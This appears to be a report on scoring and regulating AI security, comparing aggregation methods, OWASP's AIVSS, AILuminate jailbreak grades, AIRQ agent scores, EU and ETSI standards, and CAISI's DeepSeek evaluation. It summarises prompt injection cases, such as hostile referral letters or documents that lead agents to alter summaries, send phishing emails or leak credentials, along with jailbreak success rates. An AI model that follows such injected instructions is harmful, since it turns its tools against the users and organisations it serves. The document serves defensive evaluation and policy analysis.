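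Model A leads in the plain average, which weights the tests equally and so counts prompt injection for 25% of the total. If prompt injection counted for 27% and the other tests shared the rest equally, B would lead. Few people could defend 25% over 27%, so this average gives no good reason to prefer A.

Using the worst score avoids the need for weights, but the result still depends on the units. If the tester had reported resistance to a single attempt instead of 15, A's prompt injection score would be 0.90 and B's would be 0.98, assuming that attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally hard. A's worst score would then be 0.90 and B's would still be 0.75, so A would rank higher under the worst-score rule even though neither model had changed. Anyone who uses a worst score therefore has to check that 0.75 on one test is about as bad as 0.75 on another.

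### Averages and the weakest point

Averages are useful for comparing many models and for tracking one model over time. Suppose an update leaves model A's prompt injection score at 0.20 but lowers its other three scores to 0.50. The worst score stays at 0.20, but the developer can see the decline in the average, which drops from 0.76 to 0.43. An average is also less sensitive to bad luck in any one test. Adding a test can never raise the worst score, so using the worst score penalises developers who test more thoroughly.

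The objection to averaging the scores is that an attacker can target the model's weakest area. Model A's 0.99 on file checks doesn't protect it against someone who hides instructions in a referral letter, an attack that succeeds within 15 attempts in 80% of scenarios. Goel and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own jailbreak grades, which they say aren't an assessment of risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

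I find this objection convincing when the claim is that a model is secure, though attackers can choose only among the weak points they can reach.

B is clearly safer for reading letters from strangers. A patient who writes a letter can't alter the hospital's model files. If the model read only forms from the hospital's own staff, outsiders would have few ways to inject instructions, and A might be the better choice.

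An average can hide a weak point even within one kind of attack. Cisco tested 15 models with single hostile messages and with longer conversations. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for conversations. It rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models. An attacker can choose whichever approach works better, so the higher rate is the one to plan for.

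### OWASP's severity scores

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Version 0.8 starts from a weakness's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten properties of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself. The assessor scores each property 0, 0.5 or 1, and all ten have equal weight. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, validated protection.

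In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal through prompt injection, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98, which gives an AIVSS score of 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw would hardly reduce the risk.

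The table shows four of OWASP's ten examples, all of which assume no mitigation. The last column applies OWASP's factor for strong mitigation to the same scores.

| Weakness | CVSS | AIVSS | AIVSS with strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (critical) | 9.9 (critical) | 6.6 (medium) |
| Cascading failures between agents | 7.1 (high) | 9.4 (critical) | 6.3 (medium) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (medium) | 8.9 (high) | 5.9 (medium) |
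| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (low) | 7.1 (high) | 4.7 (medium) |

Strong mitigation lowers a score of 10 only to 6.7, because OWASP believes that no protection fully removes the risk from an agent. The high band starts at 7.0, so an assessor's single judgement that mitigation is "strong" keeps any weakness out of the high and critical bands. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

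The uplift also makes weaknesses harder to tell apart. Three of the ten examples are critical under CVSS, compared with seven under AIVSS. The higher scores would be of little help to a team that already has more critical findings than it can fix.

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in risk as the step from 9 to 10. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula itself subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder, which makes sense only if the steps are comparable. OWASP also recommends using the bands and ignoring small differences within them, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

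For someone with test results, the main gap is that the formula doesn't include an attack success rate. If an attack has been demonstrated, the threat multiplier is 0.97 whether the attack works once in a thousand attempts or every second time. The assessor can account for the difference only indirectly, through the CVSS attack complexity rating or the mitigation factor.

AIVSS covers prompt injection and malicious code in an agent's components. It mentions poisoned models briefly, as one way to manipulate an agent's goals. None of its ten risk categories deals specifically with adversarial perturbation.

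### AILuminate's jailbreak grades

The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests. Its draft version 0.5 starts with 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm. It records how often a system gives an acceptable response, then applies every jailbreak tactic to every prompt and measures again. The difference is called the resilience gap:

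resilience gap = acceptable responses without attack − acceptable responses under attack

On average over 39 text systems, acceptable responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

A category can have a small gap and still be weak. Of the 12 categories, sexual content had by far the smallest gap, at 6.4 points. It also had the lowest share of acceptable responses under attack, 52.9%, because the systems had already done badly without an attack. A reader who saw only the gap would mistake the weakest category for the strongest, so MLCommons is right to also report the scores with and without an attack.

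The benchmark also gives each system a grade for its rate of unacceptable responses. Apart from the top grade, the grades depend on a comparison with a reference system:

| Grade | Rate of unacceptable responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
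| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

No system earned better than "good" under attack. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 of the 39 systems, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. MLCommons didn't name the systems when it published the results, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a model.

All tactics have equal weight, which favours systems with one serious weakness. If a system always failed against one tactic and always resisted 19 others, its rate of unacceptable responses would be only 5%. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics had a large effect and one had almost none, and they note that weak tactics dampen the overall result. Adding more weak tactics would make every system look safer.

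The language model that judges the responses is another concern, because it missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses in a sample of 921 items. At that rate, a system that never broke a rule under attack would still appear to do so almost 30% of the time. The judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of acceptable responses to ordinary prompts, since it flagged only about 20% of all responses to those prompts. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the judge and not from the systems. Goel and colleagues accept that this accuracy would be too low for a finished benchmark, but argue that the errors are stable enough for comparisons with a reference system.

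The benchmark covers only jailbreaks. It leaves out indirect prompt injection, backdoors and model files, and it doesn't measure robust accuracy.

### AIRQ's review of 100 agents

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents in ten classes. The review, known as AIRQ, is led by the security company Adversa AI. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* sets out the method. Each agent gets three scores:

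- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, is how easily an attacker can reach and compromise the agent. It is a weighted average of ten factors, with the most weight on running tools (15%) and reading outside data (14%).
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, is how much damage a compromised agent could do. It has six factors, led by running code and network access at 20% each.
- Defence controls (D), from 0 to 15, is the sum of five ratings from 0 to 3, for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring.

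The formula for the overall score is

AIRQ = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5).

A higher AIRQ score is meant to be better. When D is 7, which Adversa AI regards as adequate defence, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals B, so an agent that could do more damage gets a better score. Adversa AI intends this, because the score represents how much capability an organisation can take on and is meant to penalise agents that can do little. But the suggested labels for the scores refer to risk, and the results can be very misleading, as two invented agents show.

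| Invented agent | A | B | D | AIRQ | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited and very well defended | 1 | 3 | 15 | 3.6 | High risk |
| Powerful and exposed, with inadequate defences | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.3 | Minimal risk |

A security buyer should ignore the overall score and look at its three parts. Adversa AI also plots attack surface against defence, which is more informative. The second agent would be in the "Exposed Giants" group, which has a large attack surface and too little defence. Even then, Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (2026) recommends comparing only agents of the same class and group.

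AIRQ's scores come from public documents, which an AI system collects and rates before people review the results. Nobody attacked the agents to produce the scores, but Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported in its headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document". The 11% is the share of agents that have both a large attack surface and strong documented defences. It excludes agents with equally strong defences and a smaller attack surface, which might survive a hostile document more often.

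The method does have two sensible rules. One sets a minimum attack surface score of 4.8 for any agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out, so that low scores elsewhere can't hide this dangerous combination in the average. The other gives a defence the full 3 points only if there is public evidence for it, and at most 2 if the vendor has merely documented it. Adversa AI says that outsiders can't verify 83% of the defences vendors claim.

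AIRQ puts heavy emphasis on prompt injection, and one of its factors covers the integrity of plugins and other components. No factor is specifically about adversarial perturbation or backdoors in a model's weights. Adversa AI says the reasoning and planning factors cover the model's robustness, but their descriptions are about manipulated goals and plans.

### Tests nobody ran

Most models lack some results. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a finding that, by March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Anyone calculating a total has to decide how to handle the missing results.

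Suppose model A's developer had never run the prompt injection test. Averaging the other three results gives 0.95, compared with 0.76 when the fourth is included, so the developer gains by skipping a test the model would fail. Counting the missing result as zero gives 0.71, which removes that incentive but makes an untested model look worse than one that failed badly. Since the missing score could be anything from 0 to 1, A's average could be anything from 0.71 to 0.96. B's 0.75 falls inside that range, so either model could have the higher average.

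Published schemes handle missing evidence differently. OWASP assumes that an agent has no effective mitigation unless the assessor can show otherwise. Adversa AI's AIRQ gives no points for a defence without evidence, but it also adds no penalty when nobody has published an attack on the agent. A serious published flaw can raise an agent's rating on one factor by 2 points, which adds 0.6 to the attack surface score if the factor is running tools. An agent that researchers have studied can therefore look more exposed than an unstudied agent with the same design. Adversa AI warns that an agent with a clean record should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

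A test result may also be missing because the test doesn't apply. A model that accepts only text has no robust accuracy on images, and marking it down for that would be pointless. A profile should therefore distinguish "not applicable" from "not tested".

### Counting the same thing twice

A combined score can count the same strength or weakness several times. Suppose an assessor averages five results, two of them from prompt injection tests built on AgentDojo. Prompt injection then has 40% of the weight, although nobody chose that weighting. If the two tests share most of their tasks, the second adds little information, but the shared tasks count twice.

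Severity scores can have the same problem. In OWASP's tool misuse example, the CVSS score is high partly because the agent is connected to internal development systems. The assessor then gives the agent the maximum score for its tools and for its links to other agents, which are largely the same connections. The effect is small here because the CVSS score is already close to 10. It could be larger for a weakness with a low CVSS score, where the formula can add more points.

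It is also easy to count defences twice. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP rates the attack as complex partly because the attacker has to avoid safety filters, and that rating lowers the CVSS score. An assessor who then applied the 0.67 for strong mitigation because of the same filters would credit them a second time. Similarly, an attack success rate measured with safeguards on already includes their effect, so it shouldn't be reduced further to account for them.

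Some overlap between scores is reasonable. In AIRQ, an agent's access to a command line raises both its attack surface score and its blast radius score. Adversa AI argues that the first measures how easily an attacker can reach the command line and the second measures how much damage it allows. Likelihood and harm are separate questions, but the two scores will tend to rise together, so they provide less information than two independent scores would.

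### When a score expires

Security results go out of date at different rates. A valid hash comparison holds as long as the file is unchanged, and a certified radius remains correct for the same model and smoothing settings. An attack success rate can become too low without any change to the model, because attackers find better methods. The stronger version of Gray Swan's attacking program raised the success rate against Claude Opus 5 in coding from 2.68% to 90.93% of attempts. Any average that included the older figure became misleading once such an attacker existed.

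Models also need new tests when they or the software around them change. OWASP recommends reassessing an agent when it gets new tools, models, memory or connections, when new kinds of attack appear, and at regular intervals. Goel and colleagues recommend repeating the benchmark after model updates and when new classes of attack appear. Adversa AI considers quarterly updates the minimum for AIRQ because agents' plugins and features change so quickly.

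Relative grades can change even if the system and the attacks stay the same. Suppose a system tested with AILuminate gives unacceptable responses 12% of the time and the reference system does so 10% of the time. The ratio is 1.2 and the grade is "good". If MLCommons later chose a better reference system with a rate of 6%, the ratio would be 2 and the grade would drop to "fair". Relative grades are useful for comparing a system with its current competitors, but a fall in grade over time doesn't necessarily mean that the system's behaviour has got worse.

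An overall score usually shows only the date it was calculated, which can hide how old its parts are. A December assessment might combine a signature checked the same day with a prompt injection rate measured in July and a backdoor scan of the model's previous version. Each result needs its own date, model version and test version so that the hospital can tell which tests to repeat after an update.

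## What laws, standards and government testers require

The EU's AI Act and the main European baseline standard for AI security require companies to protect AI systems against attack, but neither sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum robust accuracy, so the hospital in the previous section can't use them to decide whether 8.5% is low enough. They mostly specify which attacks a company has to consider and what records it has to keep. US government testers publish numbers, but they use them to compare models rather than to pass or fail them.

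### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed security duties in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The two kinds of poisoning include backdoors. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection or malware in model files. But it also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities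 to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and a malicious referral letter that changes a summary seems to fit that description.

Readers who know the research may misread "robustness" in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, where it concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity. A supplier's robustness report may therefore cover blurred or noisy images but no attacks. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the legal terms with the research and find shortcomings in the provisions. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Oddly, the article doesn't name cybersecurity here, though attack success rates would fall under it.

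Other parts of the Act require evidence. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses these beforehand, and they must suit the system's purpose.

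These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for AI built into products is now 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the change. If the hospital's model counts as a high-risk medical device, its provider has until August 2028 to comply.

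### The draft cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard turns a legal duty into technical requirements. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The European Commission reviews each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

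The standard meant to support Article 15's cybersecurity rules, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC sent out this version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May 2026. The German standards body DIN took comments until 15 July, and the catalogue entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027.

The Commission can cite the cybersecurity standard only after it is published. The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would take effect in mid-April 2027, less than eight months before the first high-risk deadline. EN 18286 is no substitute, because it covers a provider's quality management and not how well a model resists attack.

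The draft covers more than Article 15. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a clause on threats to generative models. Its testing chapter has clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system) and what the attacker knows. The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so malware in a model file would probably come under other standards.

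The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page. That leaves little room for separate pass marks for each attack and type of system. A provider may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility makes sense for language models, which have no equivalent of a limit of 8/255 on changes to an image, but an assessor may have to judge the provider's justification instead of checking a test result.

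The drafting process also has problems. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set out an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well, with comments from that stage held over for the next version. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft.

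### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, a third European standards body, finished its own standard sooner. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) covers any AI system meant for use, whatever its risk class. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity.

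The introduction mentions data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks specific to AI, and the definitions include adversarial attacks. The requirements then say who must do what. ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and for a tester the difference is considerable:

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment | Independent testers with relevant skills do the security testing |
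| Testing before use | Operators test the system before deploying it, and re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Developers share their findings with operators |
| Poisoning | Developers record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it | The record includes each web address and the date of collection |
| Model files | Developers publish cryptographic hashes of the components they release | |
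| Updates | Developers provide security updates where possible | Developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again |

The requirement to re-run evaluations is the most useful one for a buyer, because if the hospital's IT department follows the standard, it can't rely on the developer's system card alone. The training data record lets a developer check whether it trained on data from a website that later turns out to be compromised. This is useful because ETSI expects people to discover poisoned data after training, if at all.

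The standard doesn't prescribe a test method or a pass mark. A developer that runs 100 fixed attacks once and one that pays professionals to attack its model for a month could both report that they have tested their models. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance. According to the standard, AI systems remain at a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied its controls.

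| Text | Prompt injection | Adversarial perturbation | Backdoors | Malware or tampering in files | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Only through general wording | Named | Through data and model poisoning | Only through general wording | None; the provider sets thresholds under Article 9 |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Direct and indirect defined | Named | Through data and model poisoning | Conventional security is out of scope | Short clause on acceptance criteria |
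| ETSI EN 304 223 | Indirect named | Under adversarial attacks | Through data poisoning | Hashes and secure supply chain | None |

### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

In the United States, NIST is extending to AI the security guidance that organisations already use for other computer systems. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers measures such as restricting access and keeping logs. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting selections of these controls, called overlays, to generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

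NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The part on securing AI systems is relevant here. The other parts cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

NIST organises the overlays by how an organisation uses AI and the profile by the security outcomes it wants, so neither works as a test for each of the four attacks. The profile helps a security team find gaps in its work, but completing it doesn't produce a success rate. An overlay could eventually contain a number, because many controls in the catalogue have blanks that an overlay can fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

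### How CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models

CAISI, the part of NIST whose hijacking tests appear earlier, also evaluates Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directs. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with partners. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

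| Area | DeepSeek model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 | 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models |
| Capability | V3.1 | Best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks |
| Cost | V3.1 | One US model cost 35% less for similar performance |

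The hijacking test measured indirect prompt injection in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out login credentials. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so using it in the comparison favored DeepSeek.

A buyer can't tell from a ratio of 12 how often the attacks worked, because it fits rates of 12% and 1% as well as 96% and 8%. An agent that follows 12% of malicious instructions may be usable with strong safeguards, but one that follows 96% has almost no resistance of its own.

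CAISI presented the results as a profile, without a total score, and concluded that DeepSeek lagged behind in "performance, cost, security and adoption". DeepSeek was behind on security, capability and cost, so no weighting of the three could have put it ahead. Adoption is different because popularity doesn't make a model better or safer. Downloads of DeepSeek models had in any case risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models, which matters to some buyers but isn't a measure of security.

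One objection to the comparison is that the models changed from row to row. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that R1-0528 represented DeepSeek on security and V3.1 on capability and cost, while the cheaper American model was GPT-5-mini. Someone choosing between V3.1 and GPT-5-mini would need the hijacking rates for those two models.

Safeguards may also account for part of the gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. That is possible with DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4, so CAISI presumably reached those two through their developers' services, which can include extra protections. This makes the comparison less useful for judging which developer trained its model better.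 It is still useful to a company choosing between downloading DeepSeek's weights and renting access to GPT-5, because the company would get the models in roughly those forms.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", a claim that went well beyond the evidence. The tests covered three models from one company. None of the main findings concerned backdoors or malicious code in the models' files, which are the obvious things to check if the worry is a hostile supplier.

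CAISI's later work is the best evidence against the suspicion that its tests are set up to make Chinese models fail. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. CAISI found that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, and judged it "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. The caution is warranted because a model that resists public attacks, as GPT-5 Mini did, may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

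CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that Chinese models trail American ones in capability by roughly eight months. Before relying on its results, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to rule out a faulty setup, and it published the spending limits for its agent tests. Both practices would be useful in security testing.

A single ranking of countries isn't much help to a buyer, because a model can be behind on capability and still resist known hijacking attacks better than its open-weight rivals, as GLM-5.2 does. CAISI's profile leaves the buyer to decide how much capability to give up for that resistance.

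### Should a regulator set a number?

The case for numerical thresholds is that people can check them. If a law limited successful attacks to 5% of attempts, a provider would know its target before designing the system, and two assessors with the same test report would reach the same verdict. A word such as "appropriate" lets a provider run the test first and then argue that the result is good enough. Vagueness also makes compliance harder for honest companies. According to the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, the late standards were partly responsible for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

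The main objection is that attackers improve while the limit and its test stay the same. Suppose a law passed in mid-2026 had set the 5% limit for coding agents, using the version of Gray Swan's attacking program available then. Claude Opus 5 would have passed and would still comply, even though the stronger version of the program succeeded in about 91% of attempts. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models specifically against the older version.

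A legal limit would also have to specify a denominator, such as attempts or scenarios, and a minimum sample size. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Fable 5.1 would pass a 5% limit if the rate were calculated per attempt but fail if it were calculated per scenario. Without a minimum sample size, a developer could meet the limit by running a small test, which can easily give a rate of 0%.

For prompt injection, the objection is stronger than the case for a fixed number in law. European legislators had to pass a new regulation just to change the AI Act's dates, and attackers will adapt before another one passes. A standards body can revise a number faster, and CEN and CENELEC plan to start on the next versions of their accelerated AI standards as soon as they publish the first. But a revision is still likely to take many months, while Gray Swan's attacker overtook the July results by September.

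The objection is much weaker for file integrity. Better prompt injections won't change whether a file's hash matches, so a regulator could require a match today without expecting the rule to go out of date soon.

Under Article 9, the provider sets its own threshold before testing. This avoids a fixed national or European threshold and still prevents the provider from choosing one after seeing the result. But the provider can choose a threshold that is easy to meet, so the approach depends on an assessor who is willing to ask why the provider chose 10% and not 1%.

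### What an assessor does with "appropriate"

Providers do the first assessment of most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. Outside bodies are involved mainly with products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices.

The *Article 15* guide from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute, turns the duty into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. This is a sensible start because a missing report is easy to detect and hard to excuse. But a "yes" only confirms that a report exists, so an assessor still has to decide whether the test fits the system.

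The draft European standard sets out a workable order for the assessment. The assessor starts with the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, judges the risks, and only then looks at protections and test results. For the hospital, this means finding out who can send the model a letter or scan, and what the model can do with it, before deciding whether 8.5% is acceptable.

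| Hospital's result | What the assessor would ask | Possible judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeds in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts | Can the assistant change a patient's priority without approval? | Too high if it can; possibly acceptable if it only drafts a summary and a clinician reads every letter |
| Robust accuracy is 73% at 8/255 | Did the test use medical scans, and could an outsider alter a scan file? | Insufficient if the images were small everyday photos |
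| Backdoor scanner raised no alarm | Which backdoors can it detect, and who supplied the training data? | Weak evidence unless the provider also has good data records |
| Signature is valid | Does it cover every file, and is the signer the expected company? | Acceptable if both answers are yes |

In the first row, what counts as "appropriate" depends on the harm a successful attack would cause, so the same 8.5% can be unacceptable in one hospital and tolerable in another. If the assistant can move a suspected cancer case down the waiting list, the provider could remove that ability or require a doctor's approval. The assessor should then ask for a new test of the whole product, including how often doctors approve a wrong change.

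The assessor also has to check that the provider set the limit before running the test. If the provider measured 8.5% and then chose a limit of 10%, meeting that limit is no evidence of security. A test plan that states the limit and is dated before the test shows that the limit came first.

Finally, the assessor records the decision, the reasons for it and the changes that would require a new one. The draft standard has a clause on events that trigger tests, and ETSI recommends new tests after major updates. At the hospital, even a small change, such as letting the assistant book appointments, could require a new decision, because a successful attacker could then cancel a patient's operation even if the attack success rate stayed at 8.5%.
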